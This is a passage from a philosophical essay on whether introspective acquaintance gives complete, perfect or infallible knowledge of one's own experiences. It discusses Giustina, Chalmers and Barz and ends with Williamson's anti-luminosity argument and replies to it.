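Kriegel uses the case of Sam to show that this needs a qualification. Sam has a pathology that makes her always believe she is sad. Today she really is sad and is acquainted with her sadness, but she is tired and distracted and takes it for irritability. She also still believes she is sad, but only because of the pathology. That belief does not seem justified, though she is acquainted with what makes it true. Kriegel therefore requires some link between the belief and the acquaintance. For instance, the link might be that she would not have held the belief without the acquaintance, a test Sam fails. Kriegel is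 not sure this is the right link, but he is confident there is one.

His reply seems to meet Sellars's challenge, because it explains how a state could support a belief without making a claim.

Duncan (2021), in *Suppose We Know Things*, answers Sellars differently, arguing that Sellars assumed the foundations of knowledge must be beliefs. If awareness of things is already knowledge, it can be foundational without justifying any belief. This reply will persuade only people who already accept that awareness is knowledge, and Duncan presents it as a consequence of that supposition.

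Duncan has some independent evidence in the way people reason. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of pictures of three-dimensional figures built from cubes and asked whether the two figures were the same. When they were, the time people took to answer was proportional to the angle between them, which suggests that people were rotating one figure in their minds. Duncan concludes that they reasoned with the figures they were aware of rather than with propositions, and reasoning is one of the main things people use knowledge for. But awareness can function as knowledge without being complete. A rough image may be enough to compare two shapes, just as noticing only the dullness of an ache may be enough to justify believing that it is dull.

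*The Normative Profile of Knowledge by Acquaintance* also replies that the objection makes acquaintance too passive. Attention is part of acquaintance, and people attend to things for reasons. The patient attends to the ache because the doctor asked about it, and the doctor could fairly complain if the patient attended carelessly. This fits Giustina's comparison between attention and justification. However, the patient controls only where and how carefully they attend. Whether careful attention presents the ache accurately depends on how introspection works.

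### Is knowledge of things a single kind?

Farkas (2019) argues in *Objectual knowledge* that what English speakers call knowing their friends, their cities and their rights have too little in common to form a single kind of knowledge that might also include knowing an ache. Knowing your rights is just knowing certain truths. Knowing a person requires the two of you to have dealt with each other as people, which is partly a social attitude and not a cognitive achievement. She compares it to knowing someone in the biblical sense, an important relation that may lead to knowledge but is not a topic for epistemology.

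The philosophers Michael Tye and Earl Conee defended knowledge of experiences partly by likening it to knowing people and cities. Farkas points out that she has seen cities from a train without knowing them, so knowing a city cannot consist in being directly aware of it.

She still thinks that acquaintance is the most promising basis for a separate kind of knowledge, if its defenders give up the everyday examples. They would have to show that acquaintance is itself knowledge and not merely the only way to get it, since both possibilities would explain why the pain-free doctor does not know what pain is like. They would also have to show that non-accidental cognitive success is enough for knowledge. Unconscious stages of visual processing may have this kind of success, but they do not seem to be knowledge. Giustina can reply that information from acquaintance is available to the whole person,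 whereas information in those stages is not.

Fedorova (2023), in *Phenomenal Knowledge Is Objectual Knowledge*, reports that Farkas has since added that people may be able to express to themselves what they cannot communicate to others. If so, the patient's knowledge of pain could consist of truths after all, even though the patient can never tell them to the doctor. Fedorova replies that people sometimes cannot express an experience even to themselves.

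Fedorova also discusses a problem from the philosopher Tim Crane. People do not stop knowing things when they fall asleep or think about something else, so knowledge does not seem to be a passing episode. She uses this against causal theorists on whose accounts phenomenal beliefs last only as long as the experience. The problem applies equally to the constitutive view, because the patient's attention to the ache also ends. Fedorova suggests that episodic memory, the memory of particular events, retains the information that acquaintance provides. This would make the knowledge last, but people forget details, so the patient would probably know the ache less completely the next day than while attending to it.

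In *Knowledge-that Is Knowledge-of*, Moss (2025) argues that there is only one kind of knowledge, whether of things or of truths. She finds it in Aristotle and calls it by the Greek word *gnosis*. On her account, you come to know a stranger when something, such as a meeting or a reliable biography, gives you a "window" onto them. The window reveals them to some extent and gives you some ability to deal with them, even if you can only recognise them. You can then come to know them better. Moss thinks that people come to know cities, theorems, shades of blue and facts in the same way. To know that it is raining is to have that fact revealed to you and to register it by forming a true belief.

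One complaint about the constitutive view is that it splits knowledge into unrelated kinds. Giustina replies that most philosophers already accept a split, because they distinguish knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. If Moss is right, no split is needed. The pain-free doctor would already know pain slightly, through what patients say, and feeling it would let the doctor know the same thing far better.

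But Moss's *gnosis* differs from Russell's acquaintance. She thinks people can see a thing without getting to know it at all, and that knowing it requires some ability to deal with it afterwards. Suppose someone attends to the taste of their first oyster but could not recognise it again or tell it apart from similar tastes. Giustina would say they knew the taste while they attended to it, whereas Moss would probably say they did not. Moss allows that someone can get to know a taste or a colour very well in a single encounter. But she measures knowledge by how fully and deeply a thing is revealed, and one mouthful may reveal much less of a taste than another.

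## How could awareness take in the whole of an experience?

How much of a taste a person can be aware of from one mouthful depends partly on how the awareness is connected to the taste. If introspection works like eyesight, it will often leave something out. When someone looks at a lemon, the lemon causes a visual experience that is separate from it. Poor light can hide the lemon's dimples or change how its colour looks, and a person can hallucinate a lemon when none is there. According to the inner sense view, which David Armstrong and William Lycan defended, an ache likewise causes a separate inner representation of it. That representation could omit or distort some of what the ache is like, and a person could even seem to introspect an ache without having one.

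### Making the ache part of the awareness

Acquaintance theorists usually reply that the ache and the awareness are not separate. As Giustina describes their view, the ache is part of the patient's awareness of it. Gertler thinks that in some introspective judgements the experience overlaps with the person's grasp of it, and calls the relation embedding. An awareness embeds an ache if the awareness cannot exist without the ache, although the ache can exist without the awareness. A wall depends on its bricks in much the same way. The patient's ache existed while they were working and may continue after they stop attending to it, but this particular awareness could not exist without it.

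If the patient's awareness contains the ache itself, they cannot introspect an ache that does not exist, and no faulty signal or bad copy can come between them and the ache. But containment alone does not guarantee a complete grasp, in which the patient is aware of all of the ache, or a perfect one, in which it seems to them exactly as it is. The sentence "'necessary' has two c's" contains the word "necessary", correctly spelt, but is false about how it is spelt. Giustina allows for a similar error in introspection, since she rules out hallucination but not illusion.

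It is also unclear why anyone should believe in containment. *Introspective Attention*, a post on the Brains blog, notes that attending to an object in perception does not embed it, and asks why attending to an experience should be different. Either some theory requires containment, or people can detect it by something like introspection. Introspection is hard to rely on here, because philosophers who believe in acquaintance disagree about whether they can find it in their own awareness. Coleman, in *Natural Acquaintance*, says that he cannot, and that he infers it from the way sensory qualities seem present to him. The theoretical case often rests on the intuition that nobody could seem to feel an ache while feeling nothing. Many people share this intuition, but a defender of inner sense can reject it.

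### One state with two objects

Giustina and Kriegel go further than Gertler, who holds that the awareness contains the ache along with something else. They hold that the ache and the awareness of it are the same state.

Giustina and Kriegel reach this view by comparing three models of introspection. David Rosenthal's model of introspecting an ache has three states: the ache, a conscious thought about it, and an unconscious second thought about the first, which makes the first conscious. Another model has two states, the ache and a separate introspective state, each of which also represents itself. Giustina and Kriegel prefer a model with only one state. They suppose that every conscious experience represents itself as well as its object, and that introspection only changes how a person divides their attention between the two. Someone absorbed in a sunset might give, say, 80% of their attention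 to the sunset and 20% to their seeing of it. If they then turn introspective, the proportions might reverse.

Giustina and Kriegel give two reasons for preferring this model to the one with two states. With two states, people would be aware of an introspected ache twice, once through the ache's representation of itself and once through the separate state, but nobody seems to notice this. The one-state model is also simpler, because it relies on attention, which psychologists already need to explain other things.

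These reasons support the one-state model only if certain premises about consciousness are true. Giustina and Kriegel assume three such premises without argument, referring readers to an earlier book by Kriegel. The premises are that nobody can have a conscious experience without being aware of it, that this awareness belongs to the experience itself, and that it determines what the experience is like instead of detecting it.

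The argument depends mostly on its last premise. Giustina and Kriegel imagine two people looking at a strawberry. Both have a visual state that represents the strawberry as red, but the first person's inner awareness represents that state as having a reddish character, while the second's represents it as greenish. If inner awareness only detects character, the second person has a reddish experience and is wrong about it, but if inner awareness determines character, the second person has a greenish experience and is right about it.

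The premise seems to make awareness both complete and perfect, because if an experience has no character beyond what it represents itself as having, the awareness can't miss or distort anything. But being right in this way takes no skill, just as an umpire needs no skill to be right about whether the ball is out if his call settles the matter.

Giustina has since argued against the premise in *An Acquaintance Alternative to Self-Representationalism*. Giustina points out that someone with a strawberry in their mouth can answer at once if asked what it tastes like. They can apparently do so because being aware of the taste has taught them something about it. But if their awareness made the taste what it is, the awareness generated this information rather than acquiring it. Kriegel had already conceded in his book that no real achievement was involved. He argued that if our close relation to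 our experiences required the kind of achievement that infallibility theses describe, it would be more plausible to deny that we have it. Giustina answers that the achievement need not be infallible, as long as people learn *something* about their experiences by being aware of them.

In her alternative, the taste gets its quality from representing strawberry, and acquaintance makes that quality conscious without determining it. She compares this to shining a light on something that was already there. She adds that because acquaintance is direct, it reveals "all and only" the phenomenal properties of a state. If she is right, awareness is complete and perfect after all, and people also learn from it.

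If acquaintance works like a light, it could illuminate only part of an experience. Giustina can reply that a quality belongs to an experience's phenomenal character, or what the experience is like, only when acquaintance illuminates it. Awareness would then be complete, but only because of how she defines phenomenal character. Her claim that awareness reveals *only* what is there depends on awareness being direct, and directness, understood as containment, does not rule out illusion. Her argument that awareness is an achievement relies on a much weaker claim, that awareness gives people access to at least some information about their experiences.

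These two accounts suggest a trade-off. The more an awareness determines what an experience is like, the less room there is for error, but also the less there is to find out. If what the experience is like doesn't depend on the awareness, people can learn about it, but it takes a further argument to show that they learn all of it.

### Does attention change what it reveals?

In each of these accounts, introspecting an ache involves attending to it, and attending may change it. Brentano concluded from his example of anger that people cannot observe their own current experiences at all, and that psychology had to rely on the awareness they have of an experience while attending to something else. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, took a similar view. His student Edward Titchener and the American psychologist William James preferred to rely on memories of experiences that had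 just ended. Remembering an experience avoids disturbing it, but an ache that has ended cannot be contained in a present awareness.

According to Giustina, attention can change an experience's intensity, often making pain stronger and anger weaker. It can also make an experience clearer, so that its features become more specific, and it always makes the experience more salient. If someone angry at a rude cashier turns their attention to the anger, the anger becomes more prominent to them and the rudeness less so. Giustina thinks that being salient in this way consists in being the focus of introspection, so attention does not merely cause the change.

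Embedding does not explain why introspection always changes its object, since it makes the awareness depend on the ache but not the ache on the awareness. Giustina's integration account adds a dependence in the other direction. In the case of the patient, it requires that:

1. The ache is a part of the awareness, but not the whole of it.
2. The awareness inherits all the ache's essential properties, which are those the ache could not exist without.
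3. Some of the ache's other phenomenal properties, such as its salience, depend on the awareness.
4. The awareness is about the ache.
5. It is about the ache partly because the first two conditions hold.

Whether the patient grasps the original ache or a new one depends on which of the ache's properties are essential to it. Giustina divides phenomenal properties into qualitative ones, such as painfulness, quantitative ones, such as intensity and clarity, and relational ones, such as coming before another experience. She assumes that all the qualitative properties are essential and none of the others are. Attention changes only how strong, clear or salient the ache is, so it remains the same ache.

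Giustina says this assumption is mostly a stipulation, though she finds it intuitive. A stomach ache that gets worse seems to be one ache rather than a rapid series of new ones. But if intensity were essential to an ache, attention that made the ache stronger would replace it with a new one. If every phenomenal property were essential, attention would replace every experience we attended to, because it always changes salience.

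Whether the ache is the same one matters less for completeness than it may seem. Someone who first sees a house after the owners have repainted it sees the same house, but not its earlier colour. Similarly, the ache's earlier intensity was part of how it felt while the patient was working. If attending to the ache makes it stronger, the patient can learn how strong it is now, but not how strong it was. Even a complete grasp of the ache in the surgery might therefore leave out something the doctor wants to know.

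Giustina, in *Varieties of Self-Apprehension*, accepts part of this. She writes that introspection is supposed to inform people about an experience as it is while they introspect it. She also thinks the changes are too small to matter much. A pain may get somewhat stronger when a person attends to it, but never dramatically so, and it never turns into a different kind of experience, such as the sound of a saxophone. If some meditators can make a pain disappear by concentrating on it, she suspects they are doing more than attending to it.

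Kriegel raised a harder case with Giustina, in which someone begins to introspect their anger soon after it starts. They may later remember the original anger less well than if they had waited a little longer. Giustina replies that they will still retain more information about the anger as it was while they attended to it, and that it cannot have changed much. The first part seems right, but the second is hard to check. The person would have to compare the anger with how it felt before they attended to it, and their only record of that is a memory of anger they were not attending to.

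All of this is compatible with perfection as defined earlier, since a perfect grasp only has to fit the experience the person has now. But it does limit which experiences a person can grasp perfectly. Introspection might show people exactly how an experience feels while they attend to it and still mislead them about the rest of their lives, most of which they spend attending to other things.

### Containing a pain and taking it in

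A more basic objection applies even if attention changes nothing. Containing a quality seems different from apprehending it. If someone has a stomach ache at a jazz concert, the ache is part of their whole experience of the evening, along with the sound of the saxophone, but the whole experience is not an awareness of the ache. Giustina includes her fourth condition, that the awareness must be about the ache, to exclude cases like this. Her fifth condition excludes indirect ways of being about the ache. For example, the listener might think of "whatever else I am feeling while I hear this", which picks out the ache without drawing on how it feels.

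These conditions explain why an awareness is of the ache rather than something else, but not how much of the ache the patient takes in. Just as the thought "I feel like this" can cover pulsing that the patient has missed, their awareness could contain the whole ache and be about all of it while they take in only a small part.

Coleman usefully describes acquaintance as more than the mere existence of a quality but less than a judgement about it. Like Giustina, he appeals to the exclusion of possibilities. If nobody is aware of something purple, its colour rules nothing out for anyone. Apprehending a quality therefore changes what a person knows, and saying that the quality is part of their state does not explain where this change comes from.

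Defenders of containment can reply that an awareness is not like a box. Giustina notes that an introspective state is itself conscious, and that awareness of painfulness is part of what it is like to be in that state. A box can contain a ball without anyone being aware of the ball, but it is hard to see how felt pain could be part of someone's conscious awareness without their being aware of any pain.

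This reply seems right, but it shows only that the patient is aware of the pain. In Giustina's example, the person who works despite a stomach ache feels it too, yet they cannot tell the doctor what it is like until they attend to it. If feeling an ache were enough for a complete grasp of it, it would be puzzling that they had anything left to find out.

### What does attention add?

Giustina answers that attention makes information available to the person. She distinguishes three kinds of self-awareness. Pre-reflective awareness is awareness of an experience one is not attending to. The other two, primitive introspection (her later name for thing-introspection) and reflective introspection (her later name for fact-introspection), both involve attention.

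Ordinary introspection may combine the last two kinds. In *Two Kinds of Introspection*, Giustina and Kriegel describe someone who looks at an intricate mandala and introspects the experience. They think primitive introspection captures details too fine for any judgement the person forms. They also argue that people need primitive introspection to acquire many of their concepts of experiences. If all introspection required such concepts, people could not first acquire them by introspecting, and babies would have to be born with most of them, including concepts of sounds they had never heard.

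Giustina then compares how much information each kind of awareness takes in with how much it makes available to the person as a whole for deliberate reasoning and action.

| | Takes in the maximal information about the experience | Makes everything it takes in available |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-reflective awareness | Yes | No, only some |
| Primitive introspection | Yes | Yes, given full attention |
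| Reflective introspection | No, because classifying loses detail | Yes |

Someone who plays music while tidying the house can hum what was playing a moment ago, but must listen carefully to appreciate its detail. Similarly, an aspiring whisky expert will not learn to tell many whiskies apart by drinking them while absorbed in conversation. In Giustina's view, the distracted drinker takes in as much information about each taste as the attentive one, but can use less of it.

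This is a plausible account of what attention does for people, but the claim about the distracted drinker is difficult to test. Suppose the drinker can later say only that the whisky was peaty. They may have taken in everything about the taste but been unable to use most of it, or they may never have taken in the rest. It would be hard to tell which, because information that never becomes available for use leaves few signs that anyone acquired it.

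Even if Giustina is right, it is odd to say that the distracted drinker has a complete grasp of the taste when they cannot access most of the information. On one interpretation she cites, Franz Brentano avoided saying this. He thought that inattentive awareness of an experience is evident, meaning that the person cannot doubt that the experience exists, but he did not claim that it is distinct, meaning that they can tell its finer features apart. Containment seems similar, since it guarantees that the ache exists but not that the patient can discern its details.

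The best candidate for a complete grasp is therefore primitive introspection with full attention. Giustina argues that no other state or process could give a person more information about what the experience is like. She believes that this kind of introspection also gives them *all* of that information, but says she has not argued for this, so whether the grasp is complete in detail remains open.

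Giving an experience one's full attention is also difficult because focusing on one part of it can make the others less prominent. Giustina observes that when a listener turns their attention from the saxophone to the piano, the piano becomes more prominent and the saxophone less so. Similarly, a patient who concentrates on the pulsing of an ache may lose track of exactly how far it spreads. They could attend to each aspect of the ache in turn, but would then have to remember the earlier ones, which may have changed in the meantime.

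### Can a grasp that improves be complete?

A grasp that improves with attention might still become complete, just as a glass that is filling up can become full. Whether more attention could make a patient's grasp complete depends on why the grasp seems to improve.

When a patient attends to an ache and notices that it pulses, one explanation is that the ache was pulsing all along and they only noticed once they paid attention. In that case their earlier grasp of the ache was incomplete. Their present grasp is complete only if there is nothing left to notice, and they may not be able to tell, since a patient can fail to notice the pulsing without feeling that anything is missing. Giving the ache all their attention would give them the best grasp they could have, but even that would be incomplete if the ache had more detail than they could notice.

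The other explanation is that attention makes the ache itself more detailed. Giustina allows for this when she says that attending can make an experience clearer. The patient's grasp might then have been complete both before and after they attended to the ache, because there was less to grasp before.

Coleman's main example of an incomplete grasp can be read both ways. He describes an academic with a deadline and a pile of marking who is aware of a background stress all day but notices only its edge, as one might glance at the spine of a book. Later, while meditating in bed, they bring the whole feeling into view. Coleman concludes that acquaintance with a quality need not reveal all of it, so he accepts Russell's claim about perfect and complete knowledge only with qualifications.

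An objector might say that the evening feeling is a new and richer one. Coleman replies that a single underlying stress would explain why both feelings make the academic forgetful and snappy and make their heart race. He adds that the daytime feeling still seems to be there in the evening, as part of a larger whole. These are fairly good reasons to think a single stress lasts through the day. But Coleman also holds that whatever lies outside acquaintance is not conscious. The hidden parts of the stress were therefore not part of what the day was like, and the academic could have grasped everything about how they felt at noon while knowing very little about their stress.

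A defender of completeness could say the same about the person who keeps working despite a stomach ache, whose faint and indefinite awareness may match a faint and indefinite feeling. This would protect the claim that awareness takes in the whole of an experience, but it would make attention irrelevant to how complete that awareness is. The distracted worker's grasp would be as complete as that of a patient who had studied the ache for an hour, even though only the patient could tell the doctor much about it.

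## Can a belief about an experience be infallible?

The patient has to form a belief about the ache before telling the doctor anything about it, even if the belief is only that the ache is dull. Some philosophers think acquaintance makes certain beliefs about experience infallible. If so, the patient could turn some of what they grasp about the ache into beliefs with no risk of error.

Barz's *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts* explains why defenders of infallible beliefs have had to narrow their claim several times. They have to exclude beliefs about one's own mind that rest on a friend's word or a brain scan. They also have to limit the claim to conscious experiences, because introspection can mislead people about their own attitudes. Schwitzgebel describes a professor who sincerely thinks he believes that men and women are equally intelligent, but who is more surprised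 by a good comment when a woman makes it. Even "I am in pain" can be mistaken, because part of what people mean by "pain" may be a state that tissue damage typically causes. If so, a person would be wrong to call a feeling pain if neuroscientists had produced it in some quite different way, even if it felt exactly like pain. The remaining candidates are beliefs about how an experience feels in simple respects, such as painfulness or warmth. More complex respects are excluded because people can easily miscount, for example, the speckles in their visual experience of a hen.

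David Armstrong argued in 1963 that even these beliefs can be false. He reasoned that if two things are distinct, each could exist without the other. He took an ache and the judgement that one has it to be distinct, so he concluded that someone could make the judgement without having the ache. Barz points out that "distinct" must mean here that the two do not overlap, because a wooden cross is not the same thing as its crossbar but could not exist without it. Armstrong's claim that the ache and the judgement are distinct looks reasonable because judgements consist of concepts, and concepts do not usually contain what they refer to. The concept of a tree, for example, does not contain a tree. But if an ache could be part of a judgement, as the crossbar is part of the cross, nobody could make that judgement without having the ache.

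### Building an experience into a belief

Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, explains how this might happen. He begins with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical truth about colour vision but has never seen any colours. When Mary first sees something red, she can think of the new quality in her experience as the one red things usually cause in people, the one they cause in her, or simply "this quality". Each of these concepts picks out the quality by its relation to something else, such as red objects or her own act of pointing. But Mary also learns what the quality is like, and can think of it as the quality it is, using a further concept that Chalmers calls R.

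R is not just another way of thinking "this quality", because Mary learns something when she judges that this quality is R. Chalmers compares her to Jack, whose friend Jill is about to show him her favourite shape. Jack can think of it as "this shape" whatever she shows him, but he learns something when he thinks that this shape is a circle.

Chalmers then asks what gives R its content. He imagines a physical duplicate of Mary whose colour experiences are inverted, so that red things give her the experience that green things give Mary. The two women have the same brain processes but come to believe different things about what seeing red things is like, apparently because their experiences differ. He concludes that the quality itself partly makes up the content of the concept. A person forms a belief with such a concept as follows:

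1. They have an experience with a certain quality, and attend to the quality.
2. They form a concept whose content the quality partly constitutes. Chalmers pictures the concept as having a slot that the quality fills. This is a direct phenomenal concept.
3. Using the same act of attention, they also think of the quality as "this quality".
4. They judge that this quality is R, where R is the direct concept. Chalmers calls the result a direct phenomenal belief.

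His thesis is that "a direct phenomenal belief cannot be false". Suppose the patient forms such a belief about the dull quality of their ache. "This quality" refers to the dull quality because the patient is attending to it, and R refers to it because it fills the slot. Both concepts refer to the same quality, so the belief is true. If the ache had been sharp, a sharp quality would have filled the slot, and the patient would have had a different belief that was also true.

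Chalmers admits that the thesis is true more or less by definition. The claim that people actually have direct phenomenal beliefs still needs an argument, and he thinks cases like Mary's supply one.

### What the thesis does not cover

Most beliefs about experience are not of this kind. When the patient thinks "I am in pain", they are applying a concept they had before the ache began, and Chalmers thinks such beliefs are almost certainly fallible. He believes the usual counterexamples to infallibility all involve such concepts. For example, someone who expects a burn may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. But if they also formed a direct concept by attending to the sensation, it would be a concept of the cold quality, and the direct belief would be true.

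A belief also falls outside the thesis if it combines two acts of attention. A person can form a concept from the red on the left of their visual field, apply it to the red on the right, and be wrong. They can also form a true direct belief about each of two shades and still wrongly judge the shades to be the same. The thesis also does not cover negative beliefs, such as the belief that one is not in pain. It does not imply that people can form direct beliefs about all their experiences, because some may be too fleeting or too far in the background to attend to.

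Chalmers illustrates another limit with the case of Nancy, who is looking at a square whose left and right halves are different shades of red. She hasn't attended closely enough to notice the difference, and tries to form a concept of the square's exact shade. Since there is no single shade, Chalmers thinks her "this quality" refers to nothing. She may instead form a concept of an intermediate red that appears nowhere in her experience. Her thought has the structure of a direct phenomenal belief but is not one, and she might not realise this even if she knew Chalmers's theory.

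Nancy's belief fails because her grasp of her experience is incomplete. She tries to pick out something more specific than she has noticed, and her attention is not good enough for that. A patient who hurriedly thinks "I feel like this" does not risk this failure, because they are not trying to be more specific than what they have noticed.

Knowing that the successful cases are infallible would be of little use if there were many cases like Nancy's and people could not tell the two apart. Chalmers makes the same point about mathematics. A true mathematical belief could not have been false, but this doesn't help anyone who cannot tell true mathematical beliefs from false ones. He suspects that failures like Nancy's are the only exceptions, which would make the thesis more useful, but he does not rely on this suspicion.

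### What justifies the belief?

A belief that cannot be false may still be unjustified, like a lucky guess at the answer to a long multiplication. So Chalmers uses acquaintance, rather than infallibility, to explain why direct phenomenal beliefs are justified. He introduces acquaintance as whatever relation lets people form direct concepts of their experiences but not of other things, such as heights. If a two-metre object looks one metre tall, someone who attends to it will at best form a concept of one metre, because the concept depends on how the object looks. Chalmers proposes that acquaintance with a quality gives a person some justification for a direct phenomenal belief about it, though severe confusion could override that justification.

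Gertler separates truth from justification in a similar way. A judgement that is directly tied to the experience that makes it true is bound to be true, but this tie alone does not make it knowledge. If an evil genius were controlling someone's thoughts and made them judge that this was happening, their judgement would be true because of the fact it was about, but they would not know it. So she also requires especially strong justification that depends only on the person's conscious states. She compares her thesis to the view that reason alone justifies some mathematical judgements, a view that allows for careless calculation and biased expectations about the answer.

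Katalin Balog, whose account Barz discusses, explains more concretely how an experience could be part of a concept. Putting quotation marks around the word "tree" makes an expression that contains the word and refers to it. Balog thinks the mind can do something similar with an experience, producing a concept that contains the experience and refers either to it or to its type.

Fumerton keeps the experience and the belief separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view with the example of someone who is acquainted with a ten-sided figure in their visual field, but believes it is there only because they think there always is one. Like Sam, who always believes she is sad, this person does not seem justified, so Fumerton also requires acquaintance with the correspondence between thought and fact. Laurence BonJour requires something similar, but he seems to treat the recognition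 that a belief fits an experience as a further judgement. That judgement would then need its own recognition of fit, and so on without end. Fumerton avoids this regress because his acquaintance with the correspondence is not a judgement.

Fumerton's conditions also secure truth, though in a different way from Chalmers's. Nobody can be acquainted with a fact that does not obtain, so anyone who meets the conditions has a true belief. But the same person could hold the same belief on a worse basis and be wrong. The guarantee comes from how they are justified, and the content of the belief does not provide it. (Fumerton himself adjusts the account so that a false belief can sometimes have this kind of justification.)

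Taylor (2023), in *Acquaintance, Attention, and Introspective Justification*, builds on this difference. He holds that being acquainted with an experience is having it available for attention to select. When someone judges what they see, their attention selects a visual experience, but the judgement is about an object that may not exist. When they introspect, the judgement is about the experience that attention selects. He argues that in ideal cases this gives people infallible justification. Taylor is unsure whether direct phenomenal concepts exist and thinks his account does not need them. Even if they do exist, he thinks it matters only whether a belief's basis guarantees its truth, since a belief that could not be false, such as "5 + 7 = 12", is not justified by that fact alone.

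This account has the advantage that it can apply to more informative beliefs, such as the belief that a visual experience contains a triangle. But the justification becomes fallible as cases become less ideal. For example, if a patient can attend to an ache but cannot reliably pick out its rhythm, acquaintance with the ache gives them little justification for a belief about the rhythm.

### Does acquaintance do the work?

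Barz argues that even judgements that contain an experience can be false. Someone who sees a ripe tomato has an experience that is both reddish and tomato-shaped, so including it in a concept does not settle which type of experience the concept refers to. They have to focus on one feature and ignore the rest, and this can go wrong. Suppose they focus on the slightly irregular shape but automatically correct it, and so form a concept of a perfectly circular experience. If they then judge that they are having such an experience, they are wrong, even though the concept contains their actual experience.

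Chalmers could answer that this concept does not match the quality it came from and so is not a direct phenomenal concept. This saves the thesis, but the person with the tomato, unlike Nancy, has a definite quality to attend to. If such cases were common, there would be more exceptions than Chalmers suspects. Barz admits that his case is extremely unlikely given how people's minds work, so it is a limited objection.

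Barz finds no counterexample when the concept refers only to the particular experience it contains. But he denies that acquaintance explains why this judgement is infallible. He compares it to saying "I am uttering 'shoo-be-doo-be-doo' now", which nobody can say falsely, because saying it involves uttering the phrase. Barz calls such sentences and judgements self-verifying, meaning that they could not exist without being true. Acquaintance is not enough to make a judgement self-verifying, since someone who judges "I am *not* having this experience" is acquainted with the experience and wrong. Barz thinks acquaintance is not necessary either. Anyone who judges that they are thinking about Tuesday is thereby thinking about Tuesday, and perhaps even a zombie without experiences could make that judgement.

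One might object that people choosing between "I am having this experience" and "I am not having this experience" would know which was true because they are acquainted with the experience. Barz replies that the question of why a judgement cannot be false is separate from the question of how a person knows it is true. He adds that people might know the judgement is true just by working out that judgements of this form verify themselves.

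He seems right that the two questions are separate and that self-verification explains the first, but his suggestion about the second is less convincing. A patient could work out that every judgement of the form "I am having this experience" is true and still learn nothing about aches. The doctor is asking what *this* ache is like, and the patient needs acquaintance with it to know that.

### Are such beliefs too thin to matter?

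If someone puts a hand on top of their head and says "I am this tall", they cannot be wrong, but they may have no idea how tall they are. Perhaps infallible beliefs about experience are equally uninformative.

Chalmers answers that a belief is informative if it rules out possibilities. The lost hiker's "I am here" rules out almost none, while Mary's belief that this quality is R rules out her having any other colour experience. Barz comes to a similar view in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, though he admits he has sometimes found the objection compelling. A blindfolded person can point at random, say "this is a tree", and refer to something without having any idea what it is like. But forming a direct phenomenal concept requires having the experience, and people who have an experience have at least some idea of what it is like.

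These replies show that the beliefs are not empty, but having "some idea" is much less than having a complete grasp. Two patients with identical aches could each form an infallible belief, one about the ache's exact quality and the other about something much less specific. Chalmers allows for this when he says that two people can attend to the same patch of colour and form concepts of different specificity.

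### Williamson's cold morning

Infallible beliefs would not guarantee that people can always know how they feel. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that people cannot always know this. He called a condition luminous if, whenever someone is in it, they are in a position to know that they are. Luminosity is slightly weaker than self-intimation, because the person may have to stop and think before they know.

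Johnson (2021), in *Disjunctive Luminosity*, summarises Williamson's main example. Someone feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. They attend to how cold they feel throughout, but the change is so gradual that they notice no difference from one millisecond to the next. If dawn is at six, the morning has 21,600,000 such steps. As Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, lays out the argument, it has five premises:

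1. If the person feels cold at a given moment, they are in a position to know it at that moment. (This is luminosity.)
2. If they are in a position to know it, they do know it, because they are doing everything they can to decide.
3. If they know at one moment that they feel cold, they still feel cold a millisecond later. (This is the margin-for-error premise.)
4. They feel cold at dawn.
5. They do not feel cold at noon.

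Call the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n*, which is noon. Let C₀ mean that the person feels cold at moment 0, and K₀ that they know it then. By premise 4 we start with C₀. Premises 1 and 2 take us from C₀ to K₀, and premise 3 takes us from K₀ to C₁. Repeating these steps gives:

C₀ → K₀ → C₁ → K₁ → C₂ → … → Cₙ

So the person feels cold at noon, which contradicts premise 5. Premises 4 and 5 just describe the morning. One might doubt premise 2, since people may need more than a millisecond to decide how they feel, but Berker notes that the changes could be spread over a longer time. That leaves premises 1 and 3 to question, and Williamson rejects premise 1. He thinks similar arguments work for almost any condition that can fade gradually, including pain.

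### Why believe in a margin for error?

Williamson bases premise 3 on the idea that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong, which philosophers call a safety requirement. Berker gives the example of someone who decides out of pessimism that their lottery ticket will lose. Even if the ticket does lose, they did not know it would, because the balls could easily have bounced differently and they would still have believed the same thing.

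Suppose there is a last moment at which the person feels cold, though some theories of vagueness deny this. If they still believed a millisecond later that they felt cold, they would be wrong. So even at the last cold moment they could easily have been wrong, and therefore did not know that they felt cold.

But this requires the belief to outlast the feeling, and Berker argues that Williamson cannot assume that it does. Safety rules out false beliefs in similar situations, but if the person stops believing that they feel cold exactly when they stop feeling cold, they have no false belief a millisecond later. Noticing no change from one moment to the next does not guarantee that the belief continues. If it did, the person would still believe at noon that they felt cold, because they notice no change between any two successive moments of the morning. The principle that losing one hair never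 makes anyone bald fails in the same way. It seems true of each hair, but it cannot be true of all of them, since a person who loses every hair is bald.

Berker thinks a defender of luminosity can say that someone who has done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold won't wrongly believe that they do. Weatherson (2004) had made the related suggestion in *Luminous Margins* that the same brain states might constitute both the feeling and the belief about it. Weatherson concludes that Williamson uses the wrong version of the safety requirement and that the right one might be compatible with luminosity. People who think feelings are luminous usually think so because they take feelings and beliefs to be connected in some such way, so Berker says that Williamson begs the question if he simply denies the connection.

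Williamson's second defence uses degrees of confidence. Barz illustrates it by supposing that confidence of 0.8 is just enough for belief. At the last moment the person feels cold, their confidence that they feel cold is exactly 0.8, and a millisecond later it is 0.7999. They no longer believe that they feel cold, but they are still almost as confident of it as before, and now it is false. On Williamson's view, the earlier confidence is not reliable enough for knowledge, because almost the same confidence is misplaced a moment later. Berker objects that this standard counts some ways of forming beliefs as unreliable even though they seem "as reliable as they could possibly be". In *Are We Luminous?*, Srinivasan (2015) defends Williamson by arguing that plausible safety requirements support the margin-for-error premise if certain dispositions govern human beliefs, which is an empirical assumption.

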